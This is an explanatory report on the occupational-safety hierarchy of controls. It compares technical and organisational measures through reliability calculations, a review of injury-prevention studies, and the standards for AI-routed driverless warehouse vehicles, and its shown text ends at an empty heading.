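# Technical and organisational safety measures in AI-enabled automation: the hierarchy of controls

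## The hierarchy of controls and the reasons for its order

The hierarchy of controls ranks safety measures by how reliable they are. Removing a hazard comes first, technical safeguards such as guards and automatic stops come second, and procedures, training and personal protective equipment come last. Employers use the ranking to choose protection for their workers, and machine designers use it to decide what to build in and what to leave to the instruction handbook. European machinery law makes this order mandatory.

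A technical measure works through the design of equipment or a device, without anyone having to act correctly at the moment of danger. An organisational measure, such as a procedure, a training course, a supervisor or a limit on working hours, works through what people do. Residual risk is the risk that remains after all the measures are in place.

Engineers developed the ranking for machines whose behaviour they could specify. Many newer safeguards contain a learned component, whose behaviour developers fitted to data by machine learning instead of writing it out as rules. One example is a camera that stops a robot when it recognises a person. It could be ranked high because it doesn't rely on a worker staying alert, but the case for this is weaker because nobody can fully specify or verify what it will do. Whether the order still applies to such safeguards depends on the reasons for it.

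### Three versions of the ranking

For example, a worker might feed metal sheets into a press and take out the formed parts. The press closes with enough force to crush a hand.

The best-known American version comes from the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), part of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). CDC's *Hierarchy of Controls* has five levels. Elimination would mean redesigning the product so that it needs no pressed part, and removing the press. Substitution would mean using a different press with too little force to injure anyone, provided that it brings no new risks. Engineering controls keep the hazard away from the worker, for example with a fixed guard around the tool or a light curtain, a row of beams that stops the press when a hand breaks them. Administrative controls include training, job rotation and rest breaks. The last level,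 personal protective equipment, here means gloves. They help with sharp edges, but for some hazards, including tonnes of force, this level offers almost no protection.

ISO 12100, the general machine-safety standard of the International Organization for Standardization, sets out three steps for the designer of the press. ISO (2010) is the current published edition, and the October 2025 draft of its successor, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), keeps the same sequence. The first step is inherently safe design. The designer can make the gap between the moving parts too narrow for a finger or wide enough for a hand to enter unharmed. The designer can also limit the force, mass or speed of the moving parts, or use automatic feeding to keep the worker's hands away from the tool. The second step is safeguarding, which means using guards and protective devices against the hazards that remain, together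 with complementary measures such as an emergency stop. The third step is information for use, which covers warnings, operating procedures, and advice on training and protective equipment.

German practice ranks safety measures as technical first, then organisational, then personal. Haufe, a German professional publisher, puts removing the danger at its source above all three and describes the ranking as binding in principle. The underlying statute, Section 4 of the Occupational Safety and Health Act (official text at Gesetze im Internet), is less strict. It requires employers to combat hazards at their source, put individual protection after other measures, and plan technology and work organisation together, but it does not list technical measures ahead of organisational ones.

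| Measure on the press | NIOSH | ISO 12100 | German order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redesign the product so that it needs no pressing | Elimination | Outside the press designer's task | Removal at the source |
| Use a press too weak to injure | Substitution | Inherently safe design | Removal at the source |
| Gap too narrow for a finger; automatic feeding | Engineering control | Inherently safe design | Technical |
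| Fixed guard, interlocked gate, light curtain | Engineering control | Safeguarding | Technical |
| Emergency stop | Engineering control | Complementary measure | Technical |
| Training, written procedure, rest breaks | Administrative control | Information for use | Organisational |
| Gloves | Personal protective equipment | Information for use | Personal |

The columns do not match exactly. A machine designer classes a narrow gap as inherently safe design, while a NIOSH reader would probably call it an engineering control because it modifies the equipment. ISO 12100 puts training and gloves in the same step because a designer can recommend them but cannot implement them. All three versions separate measures in the equipment from measures in people's conduct, which is the distinction that matters most for automation.

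### Why the order runs this way

ISO justifies the order on the grounds that features inherent to the machine tend to keep working, whereas experience shows that even good safeguards can fail or be tampered with, and that users may ignore the information they are given. ISO (2003) used almost the same wording more than twenty years earlier. This justification combines several arguments, some stronger than others. They are based on how the measures work or fail, and a review of 100 studies of workplace injury prevention provides injury data to check them against.

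The upper three NIOSH levels work "without significant human interaction", as CDC puts it, while administrative controls and protective equipment require continuing effort from workers and supervisors. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the British regulator, applies the same reasoning to people who enter a machine enclosure to clear a blockage. HSE's *Hierarchy of risk reduction measures* rates a padlocked gate as unacceptable because it relies on workers to isolate the power before they open the padlock, and some will not do so.

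Technical measures still need people, though at other times. An interlock is a device that stops a machine when, for example, someone opens its gate. It can break without anyone noticing, and the fault then lies hidden until the next test. Chambers (2016), in *HSE Experience of Incorporating Human Reliability into LOPA and SIL Analysis*, gives the usual approximation for its average probability of failure on demand, the chance that it fails when someone needs it:

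PFD ≈ λ × T / 2

Here λ is the rate of dangerous undetected failures and T is the interval between tests. The formula divides by two because a fault that arises at a random moment goes undetected for half an interval on average. With 0.02 such failures a year and a yearly test, the interlock fails on 1 demand in 100. If the maintenance department lets the interval slip to five years, the interlock fails on 1 demand in 20. The interlock therefore still depends on diligence, but in scheduled tests whose records an auditor can inspect rather than in the half-second before the press closes.

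Strictly speaking, only inherently safe design acts every time. For example, a press without enough force to crush a hand cannot crush one on any shift. Safeguards do fail, and workers defeat them. ISO lists the incentives for defeating a measure: it slows production, is awkward to use, stops someone from doing a task, or seems pointless to its users.

People's reliability varies far more than that of equipment. Chambers and Pearson (2011), in *A Discussion of Some Common Pitfalls*, report the view of British human-factors specialists that an operator's reliability changes from hour to hour and differs between operators, with fatigue, illness, stress, weather and experience among the causes. They judge it almost certainly less predictable than the reliability of equipment, whose failure modes are easier to identify and count. *Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs (beyond administrative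 controls)* (Bridges, Dowell and Massello, 2026) gives some idea of the size of the variation. In its method, adapted from one by the American nuclear regulator, poor training multiplies the error rate by 10, while a misleading display or extreme fatigue, such as from a working day of more than 17 hours, multiplies it by 20.

**Protecting everyone exposed.** A fixed guard on a press protects the operator, cleaners and visitors, whether or not they have been trained. Some technical measures do not protect everyone. A two-hand control runs the press only while the operator holds down two buttons, one with each hand. This keeps the operator's hands out of the tool but does not protect a colleague who reaches in from the side. With an interlocked gate, once a worker has walked through, someone else can shut it and restart the machine. HSE prefers a key-exchange system in that case. Opening the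 gate releases a key that the worker carries inside, and the machine will not start until the key is back in place.

An engineer can test an interlocked gate before the first shift by opening it a thousand times and measuring how long the machine takes to stop. People can be tested too, but those tests provide less evidence. Bridges and colleagues describe drills at chemical plants of three companies, in the United States, Canada and Malaysia. A supervisor or engineer handed a randomly chosen operator a card describing a critical alarm, then timed the response against the time available. The plants ran 98 drills across twelve alarm responses, mostly with little warning, and the operators passed every one. The result is encouraging, but the card replaced the alarm, so the drills did not measure whether an operator would have noticed it. Some responses were also drilled only five times, and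 five passes out of five are statistically compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true failure rate as high as 45%.

This argument is much weaker for a learned component. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the Indian edition of an ISO and IEC technical report on AI in safety functions, acknowledges that the behaviour of machine-learned functions is hard to explain and their performance hard to guarantee. It lists several problems, including the lack of a specification written in advance and the limited coverage of any test. If training data leave out important cases, the model is wrong about them, and if the model keeps learning in service, its behaviour drifts from what the engineers tested. Past successes are therefore weaker evidence than they are for a gate, whose mechanism is the same each time it opens. A model that has correctly recognised a thousand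 pedestrians may still fail to recognise one in a posture or light that the data never contained.

One reason for the order is that it places the duty to reduce risk on whoever can change the design. A worker told to keep clear of the tool cannot narrow the gap or lower the force, but the designer can. CDC adds that elimination and substitution may be the simplest and cheapest options during development, though they are often the hardest to fit into an existing process. ISO therefore forbids designers to treat training, experience or ability as a substitute for safe design or safeguards where these are practicable. Without such a rule, a manufacturer could leave a hazard in place, put a warning in the handbook, and let the person at the machine take the blame for an injury. However, designers may not know how their machines will be used. A press maker may never see the factory where the press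 is installed, so ISO also calls for information from users and leaves them responsible for risks that come from their own processes.

### What the order does not say

The ranking is an order of preference, and a factory that has installed a good guard still needs the levels below it. Almost every safeguard in HSE's list comes with the instruction to lock off the isolator, the switch that cuts the machine's power, for maintenance. Safe isolation is itself a procedure, yet it is at the top of the list, above every interlock. It ranks first because, once a worker has carried it out, a physical break in the supply and a lock keep the machine still without anyone's further attention. HSE rejects relying on a "system of work" alone, in which an operator and the control system are supposed to keep the machine stationary while somebody is inside.

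CDC states that employers must still provide protective equipment while other controls are being developed, when those controls do not reduce exposure enough, and when no other control is available.

A technical measure can protect people less well than a procedure. Suppose a light curtain hangs 30 centimetres in front of a press that takes 0.3 seconds to stop. A hand moving at two metres a second covers 60 centimetres in that time and reaches the tool while it is still closing. An operator who relies on this curtain is in more danger than one who has no curtain but always switches the press off before reaching in. Curtains that trip for no reason create a different problem, because people are more likely to bypass unreliable protective devices. ISO points out that automatic feeding, which keeps hands out of the press during normal running, can trap or crush someone who is clearing a jam.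 The draft therefore has designers check, after each step, whether the new measure has introduced a hazard or increased another risk.

### What each layer is worth

The process industries, chiefly chemicals, oil and gas, quantify these comparisons with layer-of-protection analysis (LOPA). The analyst estimates how often a dangerous situation arises. They then multiply that frequency by the probability of failure on demand of each independent layer between the situation and the accident, and compare the result with a target frequency.

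A hypothetical fuel tank would overflow once a year without safeguards. If an operator responding to a high-level alarm fails to close the valve 1 time in 10, the tank overflows 1 × 0.1 = 0.1 times a year, or once in ten years. An automatic interlock that fails to close the valve 1 time in 100 would, on its own, reduce the rate to 0.01 a year, or once in a century. With both in place, the rate is 1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 a year, or once in a thousand years, but only if the two fail independently.

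The figure for the operator is standard practice. Under HSE's guidance, a person who must act for a safety function to work is part of the safety system, and a well-designed system is typically assumed to have a failure probability of 0.1. Bridges and colleagues likewise treat 0.1 as the lowest failure probability that can be claimed for an operator in LOPA. They accept it on expert judgment alone only if the operator has at least 15 minutes to detect, diagnose and act, has explicit criteria and instructions, does not need several people to carry out the response, and gets some feedback that it is working. If any of these conditions is not met, the plant has to justify the figure by calculation or drills. A response that requires someone to work out an unfamiliar fault gets no credit. Time matters because diagnosis is slow. Older data from nuclear control rooms, cited in the same paper, suggest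 a 90% chance of a correct diagnosis after 10 minutes and 99% after 40.

Not every company follows this. *Benchmarking Industry Practices for the Use of Alarms As Safeguards* (2013) found that some gave alarms no credit for reducing risk, while others allowed credit for a hundredfold reduction. The hundredfold claim is difficult to defend. *Safety Related Alarm*, a definition from the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users' Association (EEMUA), requires any alarm and response with a claimed risk reduction above ten to meet at least safety integrity level 1. Safety integrity levels are graded reliability requirements for safety functions, and here they cover the operator's action as well as the hardware. In the example calculations of *Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection (IPL)*, the sensor, logic, display and valve alone contributed 0.045 to the probability of failure with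 ordinary control equipment and 0.024 with safety-rated equipment. A hundredfold reduction requires a total probability of 0.01, so neither system could achieve it even if the operator never made a mistake.

Optimism about how reliable operators are can make a missing safeguard look unnecessary. After a petrol tank overflowed and exploded at the Buncefield depot in England in December 2005, British regulators reviewed the LOPA studies of similar sites. Chambers and Pearson report that some of these studies used an operator error probability of 0.001, which HSE's specialists regard as very low and in need of strong evidence. If 0.001 replaces 0.1 in the tank example, the operator alone appears to limit overflows to one in a thousand years, and the interlock looks superfluous.

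A plant cannot automatically claim more risk reduction for equipment than for a person. Under IEC 61511, the functional-safety standard for the process industries, it can claim a risk reduction factor of less than ten for its ordinary control system, as Chambers notes. This is no better than the factor for a trained operator. The interlock's figure of 1 in 100 applies to equipment that engineers have designed as a safety function and that technicians keep testing.

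The most fragile assumption in the calculation is that the layers fail independently. Suppose the operator's alarm and the interlock read the same level gauge, and a dead gauge disables both on 1 demand in 200. If each layer keeps its overall failure rate, the tank now overflows about 0.0055 times a year, more than five times the independent figure. In the worst case, the operator fails whenever the interlock does, so the operator adds no protection and the figure rises to 0.01. Chambers and Pearson found possible shared causes of failure in the Buncefield studies, such as one valve serving two supposedly separate layers, or one operator who both supervised the filling and had to answer the independent alarm. Bridges and colleagues rule out counting the operator whose mistake started the sequence as a layer, since the fatigue, distraction or bad instructions behind the mistake will probably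 still be there a few minutes later. Complacency can also link the layers in a way that wiring diagrams don't show, because an operator who has seen the interlock prevent several overflows may stop watching the level.

### A test for classifying a measure

The hierarchy ranks measures by how much they rely on human action, so a measure can usefully be classified by what a person must do for it to work once the danger is present. It is technical if nobody has to do anything, and organisational if somebody has to notice, decide or obey, however much hardware it contains.

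The test sometimes gives a different result from the official categories. An emergency stop belongs to the second step of ISO 12100, but it does nothing until someone presses it, so it counts as organisational under this test. The padlocked gate is made of steel but still depends on a worker isolating the power first, whereas a light curtain requires no action from the person who reaches through it. Isolation is a mixed case because a worker must act beforehand, but the lock then provides the protection. In such cases it helps to ask when the person acts and whether anyone can check the result before the exposure begins.

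Some building sites use a camera with learned software that detects people without helmets and alerts a supervisor. Even if the detection is very good, it is only the first part of what Chambers describes as a complete layer of protection, "detect – think – do". Chambers remarks that claims for operators often have the same gap. The supervisor must still see the alert, judge whether it is correct, and reach or call the worker, who must then put the helmet on and wear it properly. The camera is an organisational measure that supports the use of personal protective equipment, so it works at the two lowest levels of the NIOSH hierarchy.

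In a hypothetical example, the software flags 95 of every 100 workers without hard hats and the supervisor deals with 90% of the alerts, so the site corrects about 86 cases in 100. A model that flags 99 raises this to 89, and a perfect one to 90. Past a certain point, spending more on the model improves the result very little, and the result depends on the supervisor's workload and authority.

The alert also comes too late to stop an accident in progress. A spanner dropped from 20 metres lands in about two seconds, before a supervisor can respond. The alert can only shorten the time a worker spends without a helmet, which may well be worthwhile, especially where nobody was checking before. If the same camera kept a turnstile locked until it detected a helmet, the check at the entrance would no longer depend on a supervisor. Supervisors would still have to respond when workers took their helmets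 off further in. A net under the overhead work would catch the spanner whether or not the person below was wearing a helmet.

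## A review of 100 studies of workplace injury prevention

If technical measures are more dependable than organisational ones, injuries should fall further in workplaces that install them than in workplaces that rely on training or campaigns. In *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work*, Dyreborg, Lipscomb and colleagues (2022) looked for that difference in published studies. They knew of no earlier review that had compared so many kinds of measure.

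The review examined how well each broad class of measure prevents accidents at work, compared with no measure, usual practice or an alternative. It also examined which parts of a combined programme contribute most. An accident here means a sudden event that causes physical harm, so the review excludes diseases and strains that develop slowly.

The review included 100 studies, selected from about 60,000 search results, which evaluated 120 interventions. Sixteen of the studies were randomised trials, which assigned groups or workplaces to receive the intervention at random. Thirty were controlled before-and-after studies, which compare the change in injuries at places that adopted an intervention with the change at places that did not. The other 54 used serial measures, meaning that researchers recorded outcomes at least three times, including at least once before the intervention began. Twenty-four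 of these 54 had no comparison for the trend.

The review groups interventions by how they are meant to work. Some target individuals' attitudes (campaigns, teaching), behaviour (skills training, coaching) or physical fitness. Others target a group or organisation, and include efforts to improve the safety climate (the shared sense of how much safety matters relative to production) and structural changes such as engineering controls, legislation, enforcement and economic incentives. Programmes that combine several of these approaches are a separate category.

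The review's classes only partly match the hierarchy of controls. Its "engineering controls" include elimination and substitution as well as guards. They also include double gloves for surgeons and a new protective uniform for firefighters, both of which would count as personal protective equipment, the lowest level in CDC's ranking.

### Effects by type of measure

Most of the results are odds ratios. Suppose 10 of 100 workers are injured in a year without a measure and 5 of 100 with it. The odds of injury are 10/90 and 5/95, and the odds ratio is the second divided by the first, or 0.47. A value below 1 means fewer injuries with the measure. If the 95% confidence interval includes 1, the data are compatible with no effect.

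| Measure | Evidence | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering controls | Controlled before-and-after studies, up to 1 year | 0.28 (0.10–0.75) |
| Engineering control: safety needles | One randomised trial, up to 1 year | 0.72 (0.29–1.83) |
| Teaching and education | Three controlled studies, up to 1 year | 0.90 (0.56–1.46) |
| Skills training: box cutters | One controlled study, up to 1 year | 0.91 (0.39–2.12) |
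| Skills training: Swedish company drivers | One controlled study, 2 years | 0.60 (0.43–0.83) |
| Safety climate: changing how supervisors work | One trial, minor injuries only | 0.25 (0.11–0.58) |
| Legislation: safer needles in the United States | Serial measures | 0.68 (0.66–0.70) |
| Legislation: isolating machines from power | Serial measures, deaths only | 1.05 (0.87–1.27) |
| Enforcement | Controlled before-and-after studies, 1 to 3 years | 0.95 (0.93–0.97) |
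| Enforcement: Ontario | One randomised trial | 0.99 (0.90–1.09) |

Dyreborg and colleagues conclude that engineering controls reduce injuries more than other approaches, and that measures aimed at individuals have little or no effect on their own. They add that workers still need training, which in their view fails only when it is used alone.

The striking result for safety climate comes from a single factory, and the injuries were mostly trivial. Other attempts to improve safety through supervisors and managers had weaker results. In one study of construction foremen, measured safety got slightly worse.

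The effect of legislation seems to depend on what the law requires. The American needle law required a technical device, and injuries clearly fell. A rule that required training in surface mines coincided with fewer permanently disabling injuries, but injuries of other severities did not follow the same pattern, so the review does not attribute the decline to the rule. Enforcement has small effects that could add up across a workforce. Its long-term effect is uncertain because the review gives an odds ratio of 0.77 in the text and 0.96 in a summary table.

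The figure of 0.28 for engineering controls appears to rest on only two studies. Banco and colleagues gave young, inexperienced workers a safer box cutter and found an odds ratio of 0.51 (interval 0.19–1.37). Grimmond and colleagues tested better disposal containers for needles and other sharp instruments and found an odds ratio of 0.18 (0.11–0.29). Combining these two results by the usual random-effects method reproduces the published figure.

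Grimmond's figure of 0.18 also covers only injuries involving a container. For all injuries from sharp instruments, the odds ratio was 0.85 (0.74–0.99). Both figures can be right, because a better container doesn't prevent needle injuries at the bedside. A hospital manager who wants to know how much safer staff will be overall needs the second figure.

A clearer example comes from logging in West Virginia, where Bell studied companies that began to use feller-bunchers, machines that cut trees and so replace some of the most dangerous chainsaw work. Compared with the rest of the state's logging industry, their odds ratio was 0.27 (0.14–0.52) over more than three years. A separate safety initiative for the state's loggers, which offered company representatives eight hours of training, with site visits and incentives, had an odds ratio of 1.00 (0.44–2.27). The contrast is large, although companies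 chose whether to buy the machines, and those that did may have differed from the others in ways that also affect safety.

### When workers can choose the old equipment

Dyreborg and colleagues found the largest effects where a technical measure did not depend on a "decision-to-use" by workers or workplaces. Studies of safer needles illustrate this. Whitby and colleagues studied a switch from conventional needles to safety devices, with the old needles withdrawn once staff had been trained, and injuries fell by 51%. Smollen studied the introduction of a safer butterfly needle, again with the old type withdrawn, and injuries fell by 80%. Reddy and Emery studied safety syringes and needle-free drip systems at an 800-bed hospital in Texas where staff could still use the older devices, and injuries fell by only 22%.

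Incomplete use alone could explain such a gap. If a device prevents 51% of injuries when staff use it, and they use it in 43% of procedures, injuries fall by about 22%. The Texas devices may also have differed in other ways, so this calculation shows only that the explanation is plausible.

Even years after a hospital introduces patient lifts, a nurse can still choose to move a patient by hand, which may be quicker than fetching the lift. Schoenfisch and colleagues studied mobile lifts at two hospitals. At a medical centre, injuries did not change (rate ratio 1.01, interval 0.79 to 1.29). At a community hospital, they fell by 44%, but few staff used the lifts, and the hospital system had started to charge each clinical unit for its injuries. The reviewers suspect that the drop came from staff reporting fewer injuries rather than having fewer.

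A manager still has to withdraw the old needles, but this happens once, in advance, and anyone can check the storeroom afterwards. The locked isolator on a machine is similar in this way.

Rogues and colleagues studied blood-sampling needles with a protective sheath that workers had to trigger after use. The hospital had removed the old type, so workers had no choice of device. The odds ratio was 0.62 (0.51–0.75). The sheath is an organisational measure when judged by what a person must do at the moment of danger, because it protects workers only if they trigger it. It still seems to have worked reasonably well, though training and a campaign accompanied it. Removing the alternative may matter about as much as making the protection automatic.

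The pooled figures are less decisive than the individual examples. Among studies with serial measures, controls that work without any action by the worker had an odds ratio of 0.58 (0.46–0.71), and controls that need some action had 0.55 (0.30–1.01). These estimates are practically the same and differ only in precision, though Dyreborg and colleagues read them as a sign that automatic controls work better. The controlled studies gave 0.31 (0.24–0.42) for automatic controls, but they report no matching figure for the others. They also class ceiling lifts for patients inconsistently, once as independent of behaviour and once as equipment that staff must decide to use. The case that automatic controls work better therefore rests mainly on a clear mechanism and a handful of hospital comparisons.

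### Why the gap may be smaller than it looks

The reviewers rated 50 of the 120 interventions as low-quality evidence and only 38 as high-quality. They could not test for publication bias, the tendency for successful trials to be published more often than unsuccessful ones, because each class contained too few suitable studies. To be graded "strong", evidence needed at least three high-quality studies with estimates in the same direction, but the individual results did not have to be statistically significant. For engineering controls in the first year, the three were studies of a box cutter and a sharps container and a randomised trial of safety needles, and only the sharps container result was statistically significant.

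Some of the large effects may have other causes. After a paper mill redesigned a production line, accidents there fell by roughly half compared with another department. Before the change, accidents were about six times as frequent on that line as in the comparison department, and unusually bad figures tend to improve by themselves (regression to the mean). In New York, firefighters suffered far fewer leg burns after they received a uniform designed to prevent them. Head burns, which the uniform could not affect, also fell, by 40%, so the fires themselves may have changed.

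The choice of hazards probably also favours technical measures. Many of the engineering studies concern needles, which cause one kind of injury and which a hospital can replace through a single purchasing decision. The reviewers found no study of engineering controls alone in construction, where the layout and the work change from week to week. Many of the behavioural programmes, by contrast, tried to prevent every kind of injury at once. Engineering's advantage might shrink if researchers tested training on one well-defined task, or judged engineering controls by every injury on the site.

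A fairer test would compare both kinds of measure on the same hazard and count the same injuries. Two of the studies come close to this. In Banco's study, the safer box cutter did better than training in how to use a cutter, with odds ratios of 0.51 and 0.91. In a randomised trial on hospital wards, van der Molen and colleagues gave some staff safety needles and others a one-hour interactive session on needle injuries. The session had the lower odds ratio, at 0.45 (0.15–1.31) against 0.72 (0.29–1.83) for the needles. All four confidence intervals include 1, so neither study shows which kind of measure should rank higher.

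### A rule of thumb

Ralph Barnett and Dennis Brickman raised an older objection in *Safety Hierarchy* (1986). They argued that the ranking is a rule of thumb, which can have exceptions, and not a law. An engineer can use it to decide which measures to consider first, but it doesn't establish that the higher-ranked measure is safer for a particular hazard.

The review contains exceptions in both directions. Bull described a Norwegian metalworking firm that made eye protection compulsory and dismissed anyone who ignored two warnings. Eye injuries fell 93%, from 6.09 to 0.42 per million working hours, and stayed low for ten years. The measure combined protective equipment with a procedure, the two lowest levels of the NIOSH ranking, yet it outperformed nearly every engineering control in the review. The evidence is only a series of rates from one workplace. Still, the firm had also taken the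 decision to use the equipment away from workers, by threatening dismissal instead of emptying a storeroom. In the opposite direction, the lifts at the medical centre were a technical measure but had no measurable effect.

Gregersen's study of drivers at a Swedish telephone company is consistent with Bull's. Small-group discussions of road safety had an odds ratio of 0.53, driver training 0.60 and a group bonus for avoiding accidents 0.72. The reviewers worried that drivers might not report accidents for fear of losing the shared bonus, and they also had some concern about reporting in the discussion groups.

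On this evidence Barnett and Brickman are right, and their view is compatible with the reviewers' conclusion that the results agree with the hierarchy. Technical measures did better on average, but there were too many exceptions to choose a measure in a particular case from the average alone. A mandatory order can still be sensible, because a designer who wants to rely on a warning must then explain why a guard would not work.

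Safety professionals sometimes use the ranking to grade their work without testing the ranking itself. *The Hierarchy of Controls as an Approach to Visualize the Impact* (Ajslev, Møller and colleagues, 2022) reports on 12 well-regarded safety coordinators, observed on Danish construction projects for 107 working days. The coordinators got 280 measures adopted. About 54% were administrative, 35% were engineering controls and 7.5% concerned protective equipment. Eight were substitutions and two were eliminations. The researchers suggest that this mix may help explain why more coordination has not made construction safer. But they assume that higher levels work better and did not count injuries, so their study cannot confirm the ranking.

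The coordinators rarely proposed elimination or substitution, the top levels of the hierarchy. Other people on the projects rejected 71 of the coordinators' proposals, including about 21% of the engineering controls and 19% of the administrative ones, so resistance to technical measures was not much stronger than resistance to meetings and procedures. Even if all the other rejected proposals had been for elimination or substitution, the coordinators would have proposed these only 19 times in 351 attempts. About 40% of the observation days fell in the design phase, when hazards are easiest to remove.

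The review's main limitation as evidence on automation is its age. Dyreborg and colleagues finished their search in July 2015, and none of the interventions they describe used machine learning. The engineering controls were needles, containers, cutters, tree-felling machines, lifts and similar equipment. The review therefore contains no injury data on safeguards such as a camera that stops a robot when it recognises a person.

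## Driverless warehouse vehicles that choose their own routes

Many factories and warehouses use driverless vehicles to move pallets and parts. Older models, known as automated guided vehicles (AGVs), follow fixed routes, mostly away from people. Newer ones plan their own way around obstacles and share the floor with people on foot. Most industrial AGVs can carry 1 to 8 tonnes and have a top speed of 2 to 3 metres a second, according to *Perceived Safety of Workers in Encounters with Large Industrial AGVs* (Howey, Schreiter and colleagues, 2026).

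ISO/TR 22100-5 (2021), a technical report that ISO still lists as current, examines whether ISO's general method for machine safety, ISO 12100, works for machines that use machine learning. It compares an automated guided vehicle (AGV) on fixed routes with one that uses AI to choose its route and speed.

In other examples in the report, the AI does not affect safety. One is a laser cutter that learns how best to push cut parts out of a metal sheet. It may try several ways of freeing a part, but guards keep people away from the cutting table throughout. The AGV is different because it has no guards around it.

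### The two vehicles compared

| Step in the assessment | Fixed routes | Routes chosen by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Limits of use | Predetermined routes | Variable routes and speeds |
| Limits of space | Known movements and known contact with people | Variable movements within a predetermined boundary; contact with people inside it undetermined |
| Wear, for example of brakes | Predictable | Partly predictable |
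| Speed | Determined | Variable within predetermined limits |
| Hazard | Collision with people or obstacles | The same |
| Collision risk | Depends on speed, acceleration, mass, shape, load and braking | Additional risk from higher speed or acceleration, sudden turns, and driving where there is too little clearance |
| Risk reduction | Guards | Sensors that detect people; detection fields that adjust to speed and position; speed low enough for contact to be harmless |
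| Residual risk | Adequately reduced | Adequately reduced |

An engineer can walk the whole of a fixed route with a tape measure and find every place where the vehicle could trap someone against a wall. If the vehicle chooses its own route, the engineer has to assume that it may turn up anywhere inside the boundary, at any permitted speed. This assessment takes more work but is still possible. Nobody can list in advance how people will meet the vehicle, so ISO describes that interaction as undetermined.

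The wear row matters because a vehicle that brakes more often or from higher speeds wears out its brakes sooner, so its maintenance interval may no longer be suitable. The collision row doesn't cover all the danger, because ISO estimates only collision risk for the AI vehicle, and a sudden turn could also throw off a load.

The table also leaves out how workers protect themselves. People who work near a fixed route learn where the vehicle goes and keep out of its way. Howey and colleagues point out that this is harder when the vehicle plans its own route. They also cite earlier user tests in which people seemed to judge where a vehicle was going mainly from its movement, and perhaps ignored its lights and sounds. Warning lights may therefore not make up for the loss of a familiar route.

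### From guards to sensors

A fence and a sensor both count as safeguards under ISO 12100, so replacing one with the other does not lower the measure's formal rank. But a fence is passive and works with the power off, whereas a sensor system protects people only if the sensor detects the person, the control system reacts, and the brakes stop the vehicle on whatever floor it is crossing.

A fence also prevents most encounters. If an unfenced vehicle encounters a person in its path 100 times a shift, on 250 shifts a year, its sensors and brakes have to work 25,000 times a year. If they fail once in 100,000 times, the vehicle has one failure every four years, and a fleet of 20 has five a year. In many of these cases the worker would probably jump aside, but safety would then depend on the worker's alertness rather than the safeguard.

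Designers can make some failures safe. Under the 2023 edition of ISO 3691-4, the safety standard for driverless industrial trucks, the brakes should engage when the power fails or the truck loses control of its speed or steering, as the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) explains. This does not help when every component is working but the sensor misses someone.

### Measures that do not depend on recognising anyone

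Several of the measures in ISO's table work without identifying a person. The stopping distance shows how much they can achieve:

d = v × t + v² / (2 × a)

Here v is the speed, t is the time between detection and the start of braking, and a is the deceleration. The figures below are calculated with t = 0.5 seconds and gentle braking at a = 1 m/s².

| Speed | Distance before braking | Braking distance | Total |
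|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 m/s | 0.15 m | 0.05 m | 0.2 m |
| 1 m/s | 0.5 m | 0.5 m | 1 m |
| 2 m/s | 1 m | 2 m | 3 m |
| 3 m/s | 1.5 m | 4.5 m | 6 m |

Halving the vehicle's speed from 2 to 1 m/s cuts its stopping distance by two-thirds, because braking distance grows with the square of the speed. If a worker steps out from behind a rack one metre ahead, the vehicle travelling at 2 m/s covers that metre during its reaction time and hits the worker at full speed, even if the sensor works perfectly. At 1 m/s, it stops just as it reaches the worker.

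Capping a vehicle's speed makes a collision less severe. Kinetic energy is half the mass times the square of the speed, so a two-tonne vehicle has 4,000 joules at 2 m/s and 1,000 at 1 m/s. A cap low enough that contact does no harm would count as inherently safe design. This is plausible for a light cart but much less so for a heavy truck. An eight-tonne vehicle still has 360 joules at 0.3 m/s, and its motor may keep pushing a person against a wall after the impact.

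The site can set a fixed boundary that keeps vehicles out of places where meeting a person would be especially dangerous, such as a narrow aisle or the area outside a canteen. As long as the vehicles stay inside the boundary, the safety of people in those places doesn't depend on a vehicle detecting them.

**Detection fields that grow with speed.** A detection field is the area the sensor monitors for obstacles. It must reach at least as far as the stopping distance, so the vehicle in the table needs 3 metres at 2 m/s but only 1 metre at 1 m/s. The vehicle should select its field according to its measured speed, because at 2 m/s with the one-metre field active it would be no safer than in the rack example. The field also needs a margin for wear. If worn brakes reduce the deceleration to 0.8 m/s², the stopping distance at 2 m/s rises to 3.5 metres.

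This last measure relies on a sensor, but the sensor does not need to distinguish a person from a cardboard box. Some recent prototypes work this way. The robot in *An indoor DSO-based ceiling-vision odometry system for indoor industrial environments* (2024) runs at no more than about 1.4 m/s and slows when a safety-rated laser scanner detects an obstacle in a set zone. The wheels' microcontrollers handle this response at the lowest level of the system. *Near-Field Perception for Safety Enhancement of Autonomous Mobile Robots in Manufacturing Environments* (2025) describes a stripe of laser light that triggers an alert when any object interrupts it. The paper treats the stripe as the base layer and computer vision as a separate approach.

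### What ISO 3691-4 requires for detecting people

The 2020 edition of ISO 3691-4 required trucks to stop before their rigid parts or load touch a stationary person. *A Digital Twin Approach for Adaptive Compliance in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Zhang, Bahsoon and colleagues, 2023) quotes this clause and another that lets trucks select detection fields automatically by speed, direction and load. The older European standard, EN 1525, required only a signal that enabled the brakes to stop the truck. TÜV Rheinland's *ISO 3691-4:2020 A Standard for Automated Guided Vehicles* (2021) explains that the new wording makes manufacturers assess the whole chain, including the brakes.

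The same edition lists 27 safety functions, each with a minimum performance level. These levels run from a to e in ISO 13849, the standard for safety-related control systems. Person detection and braking control both need level d, which corresponds to less than one dangerous failure per million hours. The parking brake needs only level b.

The standard also allows operators to mute person detection under certain conditions. In TÜV Rheinland's example, a truck with more than half a metre of clearance on both sides and ahead may drive at its rated speed while detection is active. To compensate for muted detection, the truck may not exceed 0.3 m/s, and the site must add floor markings or extra warnings for workers.

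The requirement to stop for a stationary person does not cover many ordinary encounters. TÜV Rheinland notes that it excludes people who approach the truck or step sideways into its path. A truck that meets the standard can therefore still hit someone who walks out of a side aisle. At 2 m/s, the truck in the earlier calculation takes 2.5 seconds to stop. Someone walking towards it at 1.2 m/s covers 3 metres in that time, so the truck would have to detect them 6 metres away, twice the distance for a person standing still.

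### Throughput and the workers' view

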